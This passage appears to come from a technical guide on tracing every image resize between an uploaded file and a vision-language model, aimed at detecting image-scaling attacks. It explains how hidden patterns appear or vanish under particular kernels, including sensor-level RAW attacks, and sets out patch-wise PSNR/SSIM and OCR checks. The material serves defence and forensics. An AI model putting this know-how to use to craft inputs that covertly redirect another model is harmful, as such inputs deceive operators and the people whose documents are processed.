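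Calling the differences "minor" is fair if both processors use the same bilinear or bicubic kernel with antialiasing. The remaining differences then come mostly from rounding and clipping. When PyTorch's developers added antialiased bicubic to torchvision, a maintainer suggested in the PyTorch (2021) discussion that the remaining differences from Pillow came from Pillow's integer arithmetic. If the torchvision processor doesn't use antialiasing, however, the two processors differ as much as plain and stretched kernels do, and a kernel-dependent pattern could appear with only one of them.

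Torchvision's `Resize` doesn't accept Lanczos for tensors, so a fast processor for a model that used Pillow's Lanczos needs either a substitute kernel or a different function. A substitute kernel would change the resampling weights even with antialiasing on.

Users often discover such mismatches when they compare two arrays they expected to be equal. In *Unexpected Behavior in Inference Transforms of Pretrained Models*, a PyTorch user applied the standard preprocessing for a ResNet-50 classifier to one photograph, first as a Pillow image and then as a tensor. The results differed, and changing the `antialias` attribute afterwards did not make them equal. The user traced the problem to documented differences between the two input types. The test checked for exact equality, so a single rounding difference would have failed it. The user's report does not show whether the mismatch was large enough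 to change the classifier's answer.

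## Tracing every resize between the file and the model

Knowing how one library resizes images is enough to reconstruct the model's input only if nothing else resized the file. A phone app may shrink the claim form before uploading it, and the model's provider may shrink it again. In that case, an investigator who applied only the provider's resize to the customer's original photo would get an image that the model never received.

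### An inventory of the path

Up to six kinds of software handle an image on its way to a hosted model. The client app sends it, and an upload service receives and stores it. A content network, which keeps copies of files on servers near users, may deliver it. An agent harness, the program that passes files to a model and carries out the model's requests, may convert it. The provider's servers then apply their size limits, and the model's processor produces the model tensor.

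The operator should save the file before and after every stage it controls, then decode and compare both versions. If the dimensions differ, the stage resized, cropped or padded the image. If the dimensions match but the pixels differ, the stage probably re-encoded the image or changed its colours. Identical file hashes prove that the stage changed nothing, but different hashes may only mean that it removed some metadata.

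This is a completed inventory for an imaginary claims app that uses an older Claude model:

| Stage | Size in → out | Kernel and version | Other changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client app | 2481×3507 → 1415×2000 | Phone's image library, app 4.2; kernel unknown | Applies orientation tag, saves as JPEG | Saved files |
| Upload service | Unchanged | None | Removes metadata | Pixels match |
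| Content network | Unchanged | None | Converts JPEG to WebP | Saved files |
| Agent harness | Unchanged | None; Pillow 12 decodes | Converts WebP to PNG | Code and saved files |
| Provider | 1415×2000 → 924×1306 | Undocumented | Pads to 924×1316 | Calculated from documented rule |
| Model processor | 924×1316 → 33×47 patches | Undocumented | Undocumented normalisation | Inferred |

Each resize needs its own line, even when one program does two. The evidence column shows whether a size came from a saved file or was calculated, which is less certain. If there is no evidence, an entry of "undocumented" is more useful to a later investigator than a guess.

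Content delivery networks can send different versions of a file to different requesters, so if the operator gives the provider a URL, the provider may download a different version from the one a person sees in a browser. OpenAI and Anthropic also accept images embedded in the request, which removes this uncertainty.

### What the providers document

OpenAI measures image size in patches of 32×32 pixels for most of its current models, and a `detail` setting selects the size limits. GPT-5.4 defaults to `high`, which allows 2,500 patches and at most 2048 pixels on the longer side. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra default to `original`, whose limits are high enough to leave the claim form at full size. An operator who never set `detail` and moved from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 would therefore have removed a resize without editing any image code.

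The setting names can also be misleading. On GPT-5.4, `low` allows 6,144 patches, so the form would be larger at `low` than at `high`.

Anthropic publishes its resizing rule as code. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, its servers find the largest size that keeps the image's proportions and stays within limits on the longer side and on the number of 28×28-pixel patches. They then pad the right and bottom edges so that each side is a multiple of 28 pixels. Anthropic's *Vision* gives limits of 2,576 pixels and 4,784 patches for Claude 4.7 and later models, and 1,568 pixels and 1,568 patches for older ones. The patch limit usually determines the size. An A4 page scanned at 1075×1520 is within the older models' side limit, but it needs 39×55 = 2,145 patches, so the servers reduce it to 924×1307.

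These rules give the following sizes for the 2481×3507 claim form:

| Model and setting | Size after resizing | β |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 2481×3507 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, `high` | 1335×1888 | 1.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, `low` | 362×512 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 1335×1888 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.4, `low` | 1449×2048 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1, `high` | 768×1085 | 3.2 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 1624×2296 | 1.5 |
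| Older Claude models | 924×1306 | 2.7 |

Google's *Media resolution* gives Gemini 3 and 4 models a default budget of about 1,120 tokens for an image and 560 for a PDF page, but doesn't state how many pixels that represents. Google's *Image understanding* gives a more specific tiling rule, though it seems to describe earlier models. The rule cuts images larger than 384 pixels into 768×768 tiles, each of which uses 258 tokens. The size of each crop is roughly the image's shorter side divided by 1.5. For the claim form, this makes each crop 1,654 pixels and gives six tiles. If the software shrinks each crop to fit its tile, β is about 2.2.

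Billing can provide a rough check on such rules. A user reported in *Incorrect Image Token Calculation Results in Overcharging* that Gemini 2.0 models charged 1,032 tokens for a 384×128 image, although the documented rule gives 258. The charge is exactly four times too high, so the service may have treated the image as four tiles, but the token count alone can't rule out a billing error.

None of the three providers names its resize kernel in this documentation. For OpenAI and Anthropic, an operator can calculate the size of the image the model receives, but not which source pixels contribute to it. Trail of Bits identified kernels using test images that included checkerboards, concentric circles and slanted edges, which different kernels blur or distort differently.

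Customers can rule out Anthropic's own resize by setting `oversized_image` to `error` in a request, which makes the service reject any image it would otherwise shrink. Padding, format conversion and orientation correction still take place. The setting doesn't apply to PDF pages, which Anthropic turns into images at sizes the customer doesn't control.

Some size limits require customers to resize images in their own software. Anthropic rejects oversized screenshots from its computer-use tools, so the agent harness has to shrink them, using whatever kernel its code selects. OpenAI rejects any image that still needs more than 30,000 patches after resizing. In an example from OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, GPT-5.6 rejects a 6000×6000 image at `original` but accepts it at `high`. If a harness retried the request at `high`, the image would shrink to 1600×1600, or β = 3.75.

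### Rounding to patches in Qwen3.5

Operators can read the exact resizing rule for an open model. Qwen3.5, for example, is an open vision-language model that accepts images of many sizes. Alibaba Cloud's *Text Generation and Visual Understanding* now recommends the newer qwen4-max for demanding work. Qwen3.5 uses patches 16 pixels wide and merges them in 2×2 blocks, so each side of the image must be a multiple of 32 pixels. The default settings in the Keras documentation also require the image to have between 65,536 and 16,777,216 pixels in total.

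The Qwen family does this calculation in a function called `smart_resize`. A copy of the code on Hugging Face first rounds each side to the nearest permitted multiple. For a 3000×2000 page with Qwen3.5's settings:

3000 ÷ 32 = 93.75, which rounds to 94, and 94 × 32 = 3008

2000 ÷ 32 = 62.5, which rounds to 62, and 62 × 32 = 1984

Python rounds an exact half to the nearest even number, so 62.5 becomes 62. In a language that rounds halves up, the same function would produce a height of 2016. The 3008×1984 result has 5,967,872 pixels, which is within the budget, so the function returns it.

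The software therefore stretches the page by 8 pixels horizontally and shrinks it by 16 vertically. The change is tiny, but it resamples the whole picture. The sampling positions drift by one source row in every 124, so with a plain bilinear kernel, a ruled line one pixel thick could stay sharp in one part of the page and blur across two rows in another.

If the rounded page exceeds the maximum, the function starts again from the original size. It computes

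β = √(height × width ÷ maximum pixels)

divides both sides by β and rounds them down to a permitted multiple. Images below the minimum go through the opposite calculation and become larger.

The maximum pixel count is easy to get wrong. One Qwen3-VL configuration on Hugging Face lists two values, 16,777,216 under `size` and 1,310,720 under `max_pixels`, and the code that reads the file determines which one applies. With the smaller maximum, each side of a 3000×2000 image is divided by β = √(6,000,000 ÷ 1,310,720) ≈ 2.14, which gives about 1402×935. Rounding each side down to a multiple of 32 gives 1376×928.

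Other models have copied the function with different settings. The copy for Hunyuan-VL on Hugging Face uses multiples of 16, and another processor on Hugging Face uses multiples of 28. The same 3000×2000 page produces four different model views:

| Processor | Multiple | Maximum pixels | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 32 | 16,777,216 | 3008×1984 |
| Qwen3-VL, smaller maximum | 32 | 1,310,720 | 1376×928 |
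| Hunyuan-VL | 16 | 4,194,304 | 2496×1664 |
| Other processor | 28 | 451,584 | 812×532 |

A log entry with only "smart_resize" could mean any of these, so the inventory should record the function's settings and the size it returned. The Qwen3-VL configuration also specifies its kernel with `resample: 3`, Pillow's code for bicubic. Whether that kernel is antialiased depends on the library that does the resizing.

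### One file, two model views

Like Qianfan-VL, OpenAI's older models receive a small overview of the whole page as well as the tiles. For GPT-4.1 at `high`, the service fits the claim form into 2048×2048, then reduces its shorter side to 768. The resulting 768×1085 image needs six tiles of 512×512. According to an earlier edition of OpenAI's documentation, copied on HackMD, the overview is a low-resolution image that uses 85 tokens, and each tile uses 170.

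If the overview fits into a 512-pixel square, as a user describes in *Resize parameter for gpt-4-vision-preview*, the form measures about 362×512 there, and its scaling ratio is 6.8, compared with 3.2 in the tiles. OpenAI's current documentation calls the fixed part of the cost "base tokens" and does not explain how the service makes the overview, so the service could use a different kernel for the overview than for the tiles.

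An investigator who saved only the tiles could miss a pattern like the stroke in the 24-pixel row. Area scaling separated that stroke from its texture at β = 4 but not at β = 2.

Google's open Gemma model works similarly. In a reply to Marbuel in *Image tokenization*, Google explained that the encoder accepts only 896×896 pixels and that a method called Pan and Scan divides images into windows to preserve detail. The inventory should record whether Pan and Scan was on and list each window on its own line with its crop coordinates, because two windows of the same page can have different scaling ratios.

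### PDF pages and OCR engines

A PDF page has a physical size but not necessarily a pixel size. The software that renders it as an image sets the resolution, usually in dots per inch (DPI). An A4 page becomes about 1240×1754 pixels at 150 DPI and about 2480×3508 at 300. If the PDF contains a 300-DPI scan, as many claim forms do, rendering the page at 150 DPI is a resize with β = 2. The PDF software determines the kernel, and most pipeline configurations omit it.

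Google reduces large PDF pages to fit within 3072×3072 pixels and enlarges small ones to 768×768. For Gemini 3 models, it also extracts any text stored in the PDF and gives it to the model. Anthropic does the same for Claude. An unexpected instruction could therefore have come from stored text that is invisible on the page rather than from resizing. The operator should extract that text before investigating the image.

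PaddleOCR, a widely used open OCR toolkit, uses one model to locate lines of text and a second to read them, and it resizes the page separately for each. In the 2.x releases, the default settings limit the longer side to 960 pixels for the first model and round both sides to multiples of 32. The claim form becomes 672×960, so β is about 3.7. The code calls OpenCV's resize with its default kernel, plain bilinear. The second model receives strips cut from the full-size page and scaled to a fixed height. Text that appears only in the 672×960 copy might make the first model mark a region, but the second would read that region from different pixels. Later releases changed the default limits, so the inventory needs the version as well as the settings `limit_side_len` and `limit_type`.

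Tesseract, an older open OCR engine, works best on scans of at least 300 DPI, and its documentation suggests enlarging images below that resolution. Tesseract also converts the page to pure black and white, a step called binarisation, which can restore a pattern that antialiasing had almost removed.

In the earlier twelve-pixel row, antialiased bilinear scaling turned the black pixel into a faint grey of 156. If the software makes every value below 175 black and the rest white, the result is:

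| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the resize | 200 | 156 | 193 |
| After a threshold of 175 | 255 | 0 | 255 |

The difference between the left and middle pixels grows from 44 levels to 255. With a threshold of 150, the mark would have disappeared.

Tesseract does not use a fixed threshold by default. Otsu's method chooses one by dividing the pixels into a dark and a light group and maximising

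w₀·w₁·(μ₀ − μ₁)²

where w₀ and w₁ are the groups' shares of the pixels and μ₀ and μ₁ are their average values. On the reduced row, the best division separates 156 from the other two values, so the mark becomes black.

Ordinary print can change that result. Suppose 8% of a page is print with value 0, 2% is faint residue at 156, and the rest is background at 200. Grouping the residue with the background scores about 2,916, while grouping it with the print scores about 2,564, so the residue turns white. Tesseract 5 also offers an adaptive version that chooses thresholds region by region, which could still turn the same residue black in an otherwise empty margin.

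Tesseract's neural recogniser, introduced in version 4, uses the black-and-white page to find lines of text but normally reads the greyscale or colour pixels, after scaling each line to a fixed height. An inventory for Tesseract should therefore include the binarisation method, the recogniser and the size of each line it read.

### Why two resizes are not one

Shrinking an image twice usually gives a different result from shrinking it once to the same final size. When plain bilinear reduced the same row of twelve pixels directly to three, the middle output was 100. Reducing the row to six pixels first averages neighbouring pairs and gives 200, 200, 200, 100, 200, 200. Reducing those six pixels to three averages pairs again, and the middle output is 150.

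| Middle output | 12 → 3 | 12 → 6 → 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain bilinear | 100 | 150 |
| Area | 150 | 150 |
| Antialiased bilinear | 156 | 162.5 |

Two plain bilinear halvings give the same result as area scaling, because every source pixel contributes to the output. An image prepared for the direct reduction would probably fail if an app halved it first. But someone who knew about both steps could prepare an image for the two together.

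A good second resize can't recover pixels that a poor first one discarded. If nearest-neighbour scaling keeps only pixels 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, area scaling then averages pixels 4 and 6 to get 100 for the middle output. The black pixel has twice the weight it would have with area scaling alone, and pixels 5 and 7 have none.

The order makes no difference in a few cases. Two plain bilinear reductions by 3 copy pixels 4, 13, 22 and so on, the same pixels that one reduction by 9 copies. An extra resize in the path therefore doesn't always break a kernel-dependent pattern.

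A single processor can resize an image more than once. MaxText, a library for training and running language models, reproduces the preprocessing for Qwen3-Omni, which resizes an image once when loading it and again before cutting it into patches. The operation is documented as bilinear, but the code uses bicubic, and no kernel is specified for the first resize. The inventory of resizes should therefore be based on the code that runs.

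OpenAI's rule for GPT-4.1 is similarly unclear about how many times the service resizes an image. The rule reduces the claim form from 3507 pixels to 2048 and then to 1085, but the service might combine the two ratios and resize only once. The output is the same size either way, so you can't tell from the size alone which happened.

### Orientation, transparency and colour

Phones often store a photo sideways and add an orientation tag that viewing software uses to rotate it. Software that ignores the tag gives the model a sideways page. Anthropic's servers correct the orientation. Google advises customers to check that images are rotated correctly, and OpenAI warns that its models may misread rotated text.

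Rotating a page before or after the resize can change which pixels the resize reads, even when the final orientation is the same. In the twelve-pixel row, nearest sampling at pixel centres reads pixels 2, 6 and 10. If the software reverses the row first, it reads what were originally pixels 9, 5 and 1, and so misses the black pixel at 6.

A transparent pixel in a PNG file still has a stored colour. A fully transparent black pixel looks white on a white page, but it turns black if software discards the transparency. The `do_convert_rgb` setting in the Qwen3-VL configuration converts images to RGB but doesn't specify what happens to transparency.

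The order of resizing and adding the background also matters. If an opaque white pixel lies next to a fully transparent black one, the software may average the two when it shrinks the image. If it places them on a white background first, the result is 255. If it averages the stored colours and the transparency separately, then adds the background, the result is about 191, a pale grey edge that nobody could see at full size.

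A colour profile specifies which colours the numbers in a file represent. A browser normally applies it, while a model pipeline may ignore it and use the numbers directly. The difference is usually small, but binarisation can magnify it. If one program decodes a grey as 172 and another decodes it as 178, a threshold of 175 turns it black in the first and white in the second.

Programs also differ in how they average brightness. The usual pixel values from 0 to 255 are not proportional to light intensity, but most resize functions average them directly, so equal parts black and white give about 128. A program that converts the values to light intensity first gets about 188. With a threshold between those two values, the same fine black and white stripes would become black after one resize and white after the other.

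Saving an image as a JPEG between stages discards some fine detail, and many JPEG encoders also store colour at half the resolution of brightness. Anthropic warns that repeated compression can make text harder to read and advises customers to inspect the images they actually send. The inventory should record the format and quality setting at every save.

### Where the camera is part of the path

When a phone or car passes its camera's pictures straight to a model, the path starts at the sensor. *Adversarial RAW* (Li and Chen, 2022) describes the usual stages. The camera corrects the sensor's values for the colour of the light, fills in the missing colours at each pixel from its neighbours, removes noise, adjusts colour and tone, and compresses the result. The model's software then resizes it.

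Li and Chen altered the raw sensor data so that the camera software would produce an ordinary-looking picture that changed when resized. For simple camera software, they could calculate the effect of each change directly. When they couldn't, they trained a neural network to imitate the software. They report high success rates in both cases.

The attacker has to change the sensor data before the camera software processes it, which is much harder than uploading a file. The customer's claim form reaches the insurer as a finished JPEG, so the insurer's inventory can start there. A manufacturer whose device also contains the camera should save the raw data with the finished picture, because the picture alone would not show which stage introduced the pattern.

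## Comparing the exact model input with a trusted resize

An inventory lists the resizes an image should go through. To find out what they did to a particular image, an investigator recovers the picture from the model tensor and compares it with a reference resize, which is a trusted, antialiased reduction of the same source image to the same geometry. In outline:

```
# 1. Capture
tensor, other_fields = everything the encoder is about to receive
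log the shape, number type, minimum, maximum and SHA-256 hash

# 2. Recover the model view
put patches and tiles back in their places
for each colour channel c:
    view[c] = 255 × (tensor[c] × std[c] + mean[c])
save view as an unrounded array and as a PNG, at its own size

# 3. Build the reference
pixels = decode(source image)
reference = antialiased resize of pixels
            (same size, same crop, same pixel centres)
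save reference in the same two forms

# 4. Compare
for each 16×16 patch, moving 8 pixels at a time:
    compute maximum difference, mean difference, PSNR and SSIM
draw a difference map
run the same OCR on view, reference and source image
flag the image if its worst patch is beyond the clean-image threshold
```

### Capturing the tensor

Developers should capture the model input at the last point before the encoder. For a Hugging Face Transformers model, that is usually the image processor's output, but other code may change the array afterwards. To check, a developer using PyTorch can attach a forward pre-hook to the encoder, a function that receives the encoder's input just before the encoder runs. If that input matches the processor's output on a few test images, capturing the processor's output is enough. The capture should run on the production server, because a developer's laptop may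 have different library versions.

Many deployments convert the tensor to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, to save memory. Between 2 and 4, bfloat16 numbers are 0.0156 apart, while neighbouring brightness levels in CLIP's blue channel are 0.0142 apart, so two of the brightest blue levels become the same number. Capturing the array before this conversion avoids the loss.

The input array's shape shows how the processor arranged the picture. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) lists the shapes for two open VLMs. LLaVA-1.5 received 1×3×336×336, an ordinary picture with three colour channels. Qwen2.5-VL received 1024×1176, a list of 1,024 patches of 1,176 numbers each.

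The minimum and maximum input values reveal mistakes in normalisation. With CLIP's constants, the red channel runs from −1.79 for black to 1.93 for white. If the software divides by 255 twice, which is an easy mistake, every red value falls between −1.79 and −1.78, and the model receives an almost uniformly black image.

A SHA-256 hash is a short fingerprint of a block of data. Cakiroglu and colleagues computed a single hash over every field the processor returned. They included each array's name, number type, byte order, shape and raw bytes, because the same bytes in another shape make a different picture. They changed one element of each field in turn and confirmed that the hash changed. Some of these fields contain the prompt, so the prompt must stay the same when using such a hash to compare images.

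Matching hashes mean that the model received identical input. A single pixel that rounds differently is enough to change the hash, so if the hashes differ, the investigator still has to compare the pictures.

### Turning the tensor back into a picture

Undoing the normalisation takes one line of arithmetic per channel. If z is a value in the tensor, μ the channel's mean and σ its standard deviation, the pixel value is

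v = 255 × (zσ + μ)

Converting the model input back to pixel values requires the same normalization mean and standard deviation that the pipeline used. In the Qwen3-VL configuration described earlier, a white pixel is 1 in every channel. Decoding it with CLIP's constants gives red 191, green 183 and blue 174, so a white page that comes out beige is a sign of the wrong constants. A test picture with a red square shows whether the code has swapped red and blue.

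If the pipeline rounded its pixels after resizing, the recovered values should be very close to whole numbers. Fractions suggest that it resized in floating point. Values below 0 or above 255 suggest that a bicubic or Lanczos kernel overshot and nothing clipped the result. An ordinary PNG can't store fractions or out-of-range values, so the procedure also saves the unrounded array.

Rebuilding an image from patches takes more care. In Qwen2.5-VL, each patch has 3 × 2 × 14 × 14 = 1,176 numbers, for three colour channels, two frames and 14×14 pixels. The processor stores a still image twice because the model also accepts video and takes frames in pairs. A separate field gives the grid, here 32 rows by 32 columns, which makes the picture 448 pixels wide. The processor lists the patches in the 2×2 blocks that the model later merges, so the third patch in the list belongs at the start of the second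 row. Laying the patches out from left to right, row by row, scrambles the text.

A simple check is to run the recovered picture through the normalisation and patching code again, without the resize. The result should match the captured tensor, apart from tiny floating-point errors.

For a tiled model, the investigator places each tile according to its crop coordinates and keeps the overview as a separate picture. VisualPRM-8B, the third model Cakiroglu and colleagues tested, received nine tiles at β = 2 and an overview at β = 6. The researchers treated two images as identical only if all the tiles, the overview and every other field matched. A comparison with a reference likewise has to cover all ten pictures.

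A recovered claim form contains the same personal details as the original, so the saved captures need the same protection.

### Building the reference resize

The reference resize should differ from the pipeline's only in its kernel. Otherwise, the comparison will show differences unrelated to which source pixels contributed to the output.

Decoders that implement the same standard can return slightly different pixels, so both resizes should start from the output of the same decoder. For this reason, *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) compares four decoding libraries as well as several resize functions. The reference must also apply the same rotation and colour conversion as the model's preprocessing.

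The best kernel for the reference is usually the antialiased version of the one in the pipeline. For example, using an antialiased bilinear reference for a bilinear pipeline keeps harmless differences small. Antialiasing matters more than the exact choice of kernel, as the earlier face test by Parmar and colleagues showed.

Rounding the resized height can shift a crop. Suppose the pipeline scales the claim form to 256 pixels wide, which makes it exactly 361.87 pixels high, and keeps the central 224×224. A program that drops the fraction gets 361 rows, and its crop starts at row 68 if it also rounds the starting row down. One that rounds the height to 362 starts at row 69, and this one-row difference is enough to make every line of print look different.

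A mismatch in pixel centres has a similar effect. At β = 4, the two common conventions differ by 1.5 source pixels, or 0.375 of an output pixel. With area scaling, this can change an output pixel on a black-and-white edge by 0.375 × 255 ≈ 96 levels. The difference map would show an outline around every letter, positive on one side and negative on the other. An investigator who sees such outlines should fix the alignment before looking for anything suspicious.

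Some programs take a scaling factor instead of an output size, which can also move the sampling positions. Shocher (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, gives a formula that lines up the centres of the two images. In the notation used so far, it is

g(p) = pβ + (n − 1)/2 − β(n′ − 1)/2

Shocher's formula is the same as the half-pixel formula when n is exactly β times n′. Otherwise the positions can differ. For example, reducing a row of ten pixels by a factor of 4 gives 2.5, which rounds up to three output pixels. Shocher's formula places them at 0.5, 4.5 and 8.5. A program that recalculates β as 10/3 and uses the half-pixel formula places them at about 1.17, 4.5 and 7.83. The middle positions match, but those at the ends differ by two thirds of a source pixel.

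If the path contains several resizes, comparing its output with a single-step reference introduces differences caused by the number of steps. Shocher reduced 50 image crops from 2047 pixels to 255 in one to five steps. With ordinary library functions, the number of steps changed the output pixels and some of a classifier's top predictions. The experiment did not establish which number of steps gave the most accurate predictions.

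Two references are useful in this case. One repeats every step with antialiased kernels, so that only the kernels differ from the real path. The other resizes the source image directly to the final size and shows the combined effect of the whole path. Both must start from the earliest file available. If a phone app's poor resize had already made a pattern appear, a reference made from the app's output would contain the pattern too.

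### Why a thumbnail is a poor substitute

A harmless test page shows how misleading a thumbnail can be, though using one is tempting because it already exists and is about as small as the model input.

The white 1568×1568-pixel page has a square, 336 pixels wide, of single-pixel black dots spaced seven pixels apart in each direction. The pipeline reduces the page to 224×224 with plain bilinear scaling, so β = 7. Because 7 is odd, the scaling copies one pixel in every 49, and inside the square the copied pixels are the dots.

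| Copy of the page | Kernel | Size | Value inside the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model view | Plain bilinear | 224×224 | 0 |
| Reference resize | Antialiased bilinear | 224×224 | 250 |
| Thumbnail A | Area | 112×112 | 250 |
| Thumbnail B | Plain bilinear | 112×112 | 255 |

The model receives a solid black square 48 pixels wide. Both thumbnails look like a blank page, because few people would notice the difference between 250 and 255. Thumbnail B looks clean even though the same function made it. At β = 14, the function averages pixels midway between the dots and misses every dot.

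Lohn tested the effect of size on 1,000 images, each with one photograph hidden in another. The images were 2000×2000 pixels and designed to reveal the hidden photograph when plain bilinear resizing reduced them to 299×299. At that size, the Inception V3 classifier gave the hidden photograph's label 86.6% of the time. When the same function reduced the images to 224×224, VGG16 almost never gave the hidden label as its top answer. But its accuracy on the visible photograph fell from 71.3% to 34.3%, so a thumbnail at the wrong size might look damaged without showing the hidden photograph.

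When Lohn turned on antialiasing and kept the size at 299×299, Inception gave the visible photograph's label 82.1% of the time and the hidden photograph's label 0.3% of the time. Comparing the model view with a reference resize works the same way, and this result shows why the two need to be the same size.

Many thumbnails are JPEGs, and the compression adds another difference. Parmar and colleagues found that JPEG compression changed a classifier's features more for smaller images, so a JPEG thumbnail is unsuitable as a baseline for measuring small differences.

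Even the correct PNG can look wrong on a screen. A browser may use its own kernel to enlarge a 224-pixel image to fill a window, and a high-density display may use four screen pixels for each image pixel. The investigator should display the model view at its actual size, or enlarge it by a whole-number factor with nearest-neighbour scaling, which repeats pixels without blending them.

### A tolerance for rounding

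Normalisation changes the size of a one-level difference. In CLIP's red channel, where the standard deviation is 0.2686, one brightness level out of 255 becomes

(1/255) ÷ 0.2686 ≈ 0.0146

A tolerance slightly above this, such as 0.015, accepts a pixel that rounded differently but rejects a difference of two levels. A tolerance of 0.00001 will make the test fail on harmless rounding, while 0.1 would accept differences of almost seven levels.

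After normalisation, a difference of one 8-bit brightness level becomes about 0.0150 in CLIP's green channel, 0.0142 in its blue channel and 0.0078 in a model that uses a standard deviation of 0.5. Undoing the normalisation before comparing allows the same tolerance of one brightness level for every channel and model.

This tolerance suits two runs that should produce the same resize, such as runs before and after a library upgrade. The model view and the reference come from different kernels, so they normally differ by more than one level, and the investigator needs a way to tell ordinary differences from suspicious ones.

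### Comparing patch by patch

For 8-bit images, Quiring and colleagues compute PSNR from the mean squared error (MSE) as

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255) − 10 log₁₀(MSE)

Suppose the model view measures 224×224 pixels and differs from the reference by 60 levels in three 16×16 patches, roughly the area of a short word. Everything else is identical. The image has 14 × 14 = 196 patches, so

MSE = 60² × 3/196 ≈ 55.1

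and the PSNR for the whole image is 30.7 decibels. The mean difference is less than one level. By the 25-decibel standard used earlier, the two pictures are a strong match.

Within an affected patch, the MSE is 60² = 3,600 and the PSNR is 12.6 decibels, which is a very poor match. The change is therefore obvious in a patch-by-patch comparison but easy to miss in a global one.

The problem gets worse when the model receives a larger image. At 1624×2296, the size at which newer Claude models receive the claim form, the same three patches give a global PSNR of 49.4 decibels. Rounding that changed every pixel on the page by one level would give 48.1 decibels. A page with an altered word would therefore score as a better match than a page with harmless rounding. In the 2023 tests by Quiring and colleagues, detectors that used global PSNR or SSIM did no better than guessing when only a small area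 had changed.

The patches should overlap. If a 16×16 mark falls where four patches meet, each patch contains only a quarter of it and scores 18.6 decibels instead of 12.6. Moving the patch 8 pixels at a time ensures that at least one patch covers more than half of the mark, so the lowest score is at most about 15.1 decibels.

SSIM detects a different kind of change. For two patches x and y it is

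SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) ÷ ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂))

Here μ is a patch's average, σ² is its variance, and σₓᵧ is the covariance between the two patches. The constants C₁ and C₂, normally 6.5 and 58.5 for 8-bit images, prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1.

If a blank patch darkens evenly from 255 to 195, SSIM is still 0.97, although PSNR is only 12.6 decibels. If a blank patch of 200 gains a faint pattern of 190 and 210, PSNR is fairly high at 28.1 decibels, but SSIM drops to 0.37. Computing both is worthwhile because each can miss errors that the other detects. The maximum difference also helps detect errors in isolated pixels, which may barely change the averages.

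A difference map, made by subtracting the reference from the model view and adding 128, shows where the two differ. Grey means no change, and lighter or darker areas are where the model view is brighter or darker than the reference. Thin outlines around all the print usually come from a misalignment or an ordinary difference between kernels. A compact shape or a line of letters where the reference is blank needs a closer look.

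### Reading the text in each copy

OCR can show whether a difference contains words. The investigator runs the same engine, with the same settings, on the model view, the reference and the full-size source image. OCR engines also resize images, so it helps to first enlarge the model view and the reference by the same whole-number factor. Words found only in the model view suggest a kernel-dependent pattern, while words found in both small copies but not in the source suggest a size-dependent one.

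At small sizes, OCR often reads the same word differently in the two copies, for example as "claim" in one and "ciaim" in the other. It helps to ignore small spelling differences at the same position and look for whole words in one copy where the other has none. A person should confirm the result, because OCR can miss text that a VLM would read.

Words that appear only in the source were probably too small to survive. Comparing the two small copies can't reveal this loss, because both may have lost the same detail. In an extreme case, Cakiroglu and colleagues made 45 pairs of images for three open VLMs, with two marks in one image and three in the other, and each pair produced identical tensors. The extra mark was visible at full size but cancelled out exactly in the resize. They also found patterns that vanish this way with Pillow's box filter, which averages blocks of pixels as area scaling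 does. A reference made with another kernel might therefore lose such a mark too.

Cakiroglu and colleagues note that natural images are rarely the right size for this exact cancellation. Ordinary loss of small print is much more common, and it is a good reason to include the source image in every OCR comparison.

### Setting thresholds on clean images

A difference threshold that works for photographs will reject most forms. Suppose a claim form has a black table line one pixel thick and the pipeline reduces the page by β = 4 with plain bilinear interpolation. The output is about 128 if the line falls on a row that the kernel samples, and 255 if it falls on a skipped row. Area scaling gives 191 in both cases, so the two methods differ by about 64 levels along the line.

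In a 16×16 patch, the line occupies one row in sixteen, so this benign difference gives a PSNR of about 24 decibels. In the test by Parmar and colleagues, whole face photographs scored above 35 decibels, even with nearest-neighbour sampling. Unaltered images of small print, fabric and halftone pictures can also differ strongly between kernels.

The thresholds should come from clean images that resemble the deployment's real traffic, with the same scanners, phones, file formats and page sizes. Files the operator created or scanned itself are safest. For each image, the operator records the lowest PSNR and SSIM of any patch, then sets the thresholds to flag an acceptable share of the clean images. Photographs, printed forms and screenshots usually need separate thresholds, and so do very different scaling ratios.

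In 2023, Quiring and colleagues set each detector's threshold on half of 585 unmodified photographs, aiming for 1% false alarms, and checked it on the other half. In their tests of whole-image changes, the average false-alarm rate on the second half ranged from 0% to 1.8%, depending on the detector. With about 290 images, a 1% threshold depends on only three of them, so an operator who wants a dependable threshold needs several thousand images.

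The 1% false-alarm rate has to apply to images, not patches. The claim form at 924×1306 has about 4,700 non-overlapping 16×16-pixel patches, so a threshold that flagged 1% of clean patches would mark about 47 of them on a typical clean page. Even at 1% per image, a system that receives 10,000 pages a day would raise about 100 false alarms daily.

A relative score can reduce false alarms on pages that differ slightly everywhere. In their patch-based detector, Quiring and colleagues subtract the lowest patch PSNR from the average patch PSNR. The difference is small for a page full of ruled lines, because the average is low too, and large for a page with one altered word. Identical patches have an infinite PSNR, so the code needs an upper limit, such as 60 decibels. In the example with three altered patches, the average would be 59.3, the minimum 12.6 and the difference 46.7.

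No pixel threshold separates every case. If thin strokes differ by 60 levels but cover only a tenth of a patch, the patch's PSNR is 22.6 decibels, barely below that of the harmless table line. Comparing OCR output is more useful here because OCR does not read a table line as a word.

### Test charts for library upgrades

The same comparison can run automatically whenever someone upgrades a library. Ordinary photographs are poor test images because a serious change in the resize may alter them only slightly. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* used a 6×6-pixel synthetic image to magnify the differences between resize methods, and their outputs differed hugely.

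A checkerboard of single black and white pixels is one of the simplest test charts. A correct reduction should turn it into an even mid-grey with a value of about 127.5.

| Method | Result at β = 2 | Result at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest, at pixel centres | All black or all white | A checkerboard of 0 and 255 |
| Plain bilinear | 127.5 | A checkerboard of 0 and 255 |
| Area | 127.5 | A checkerboard of 113 and 142 |
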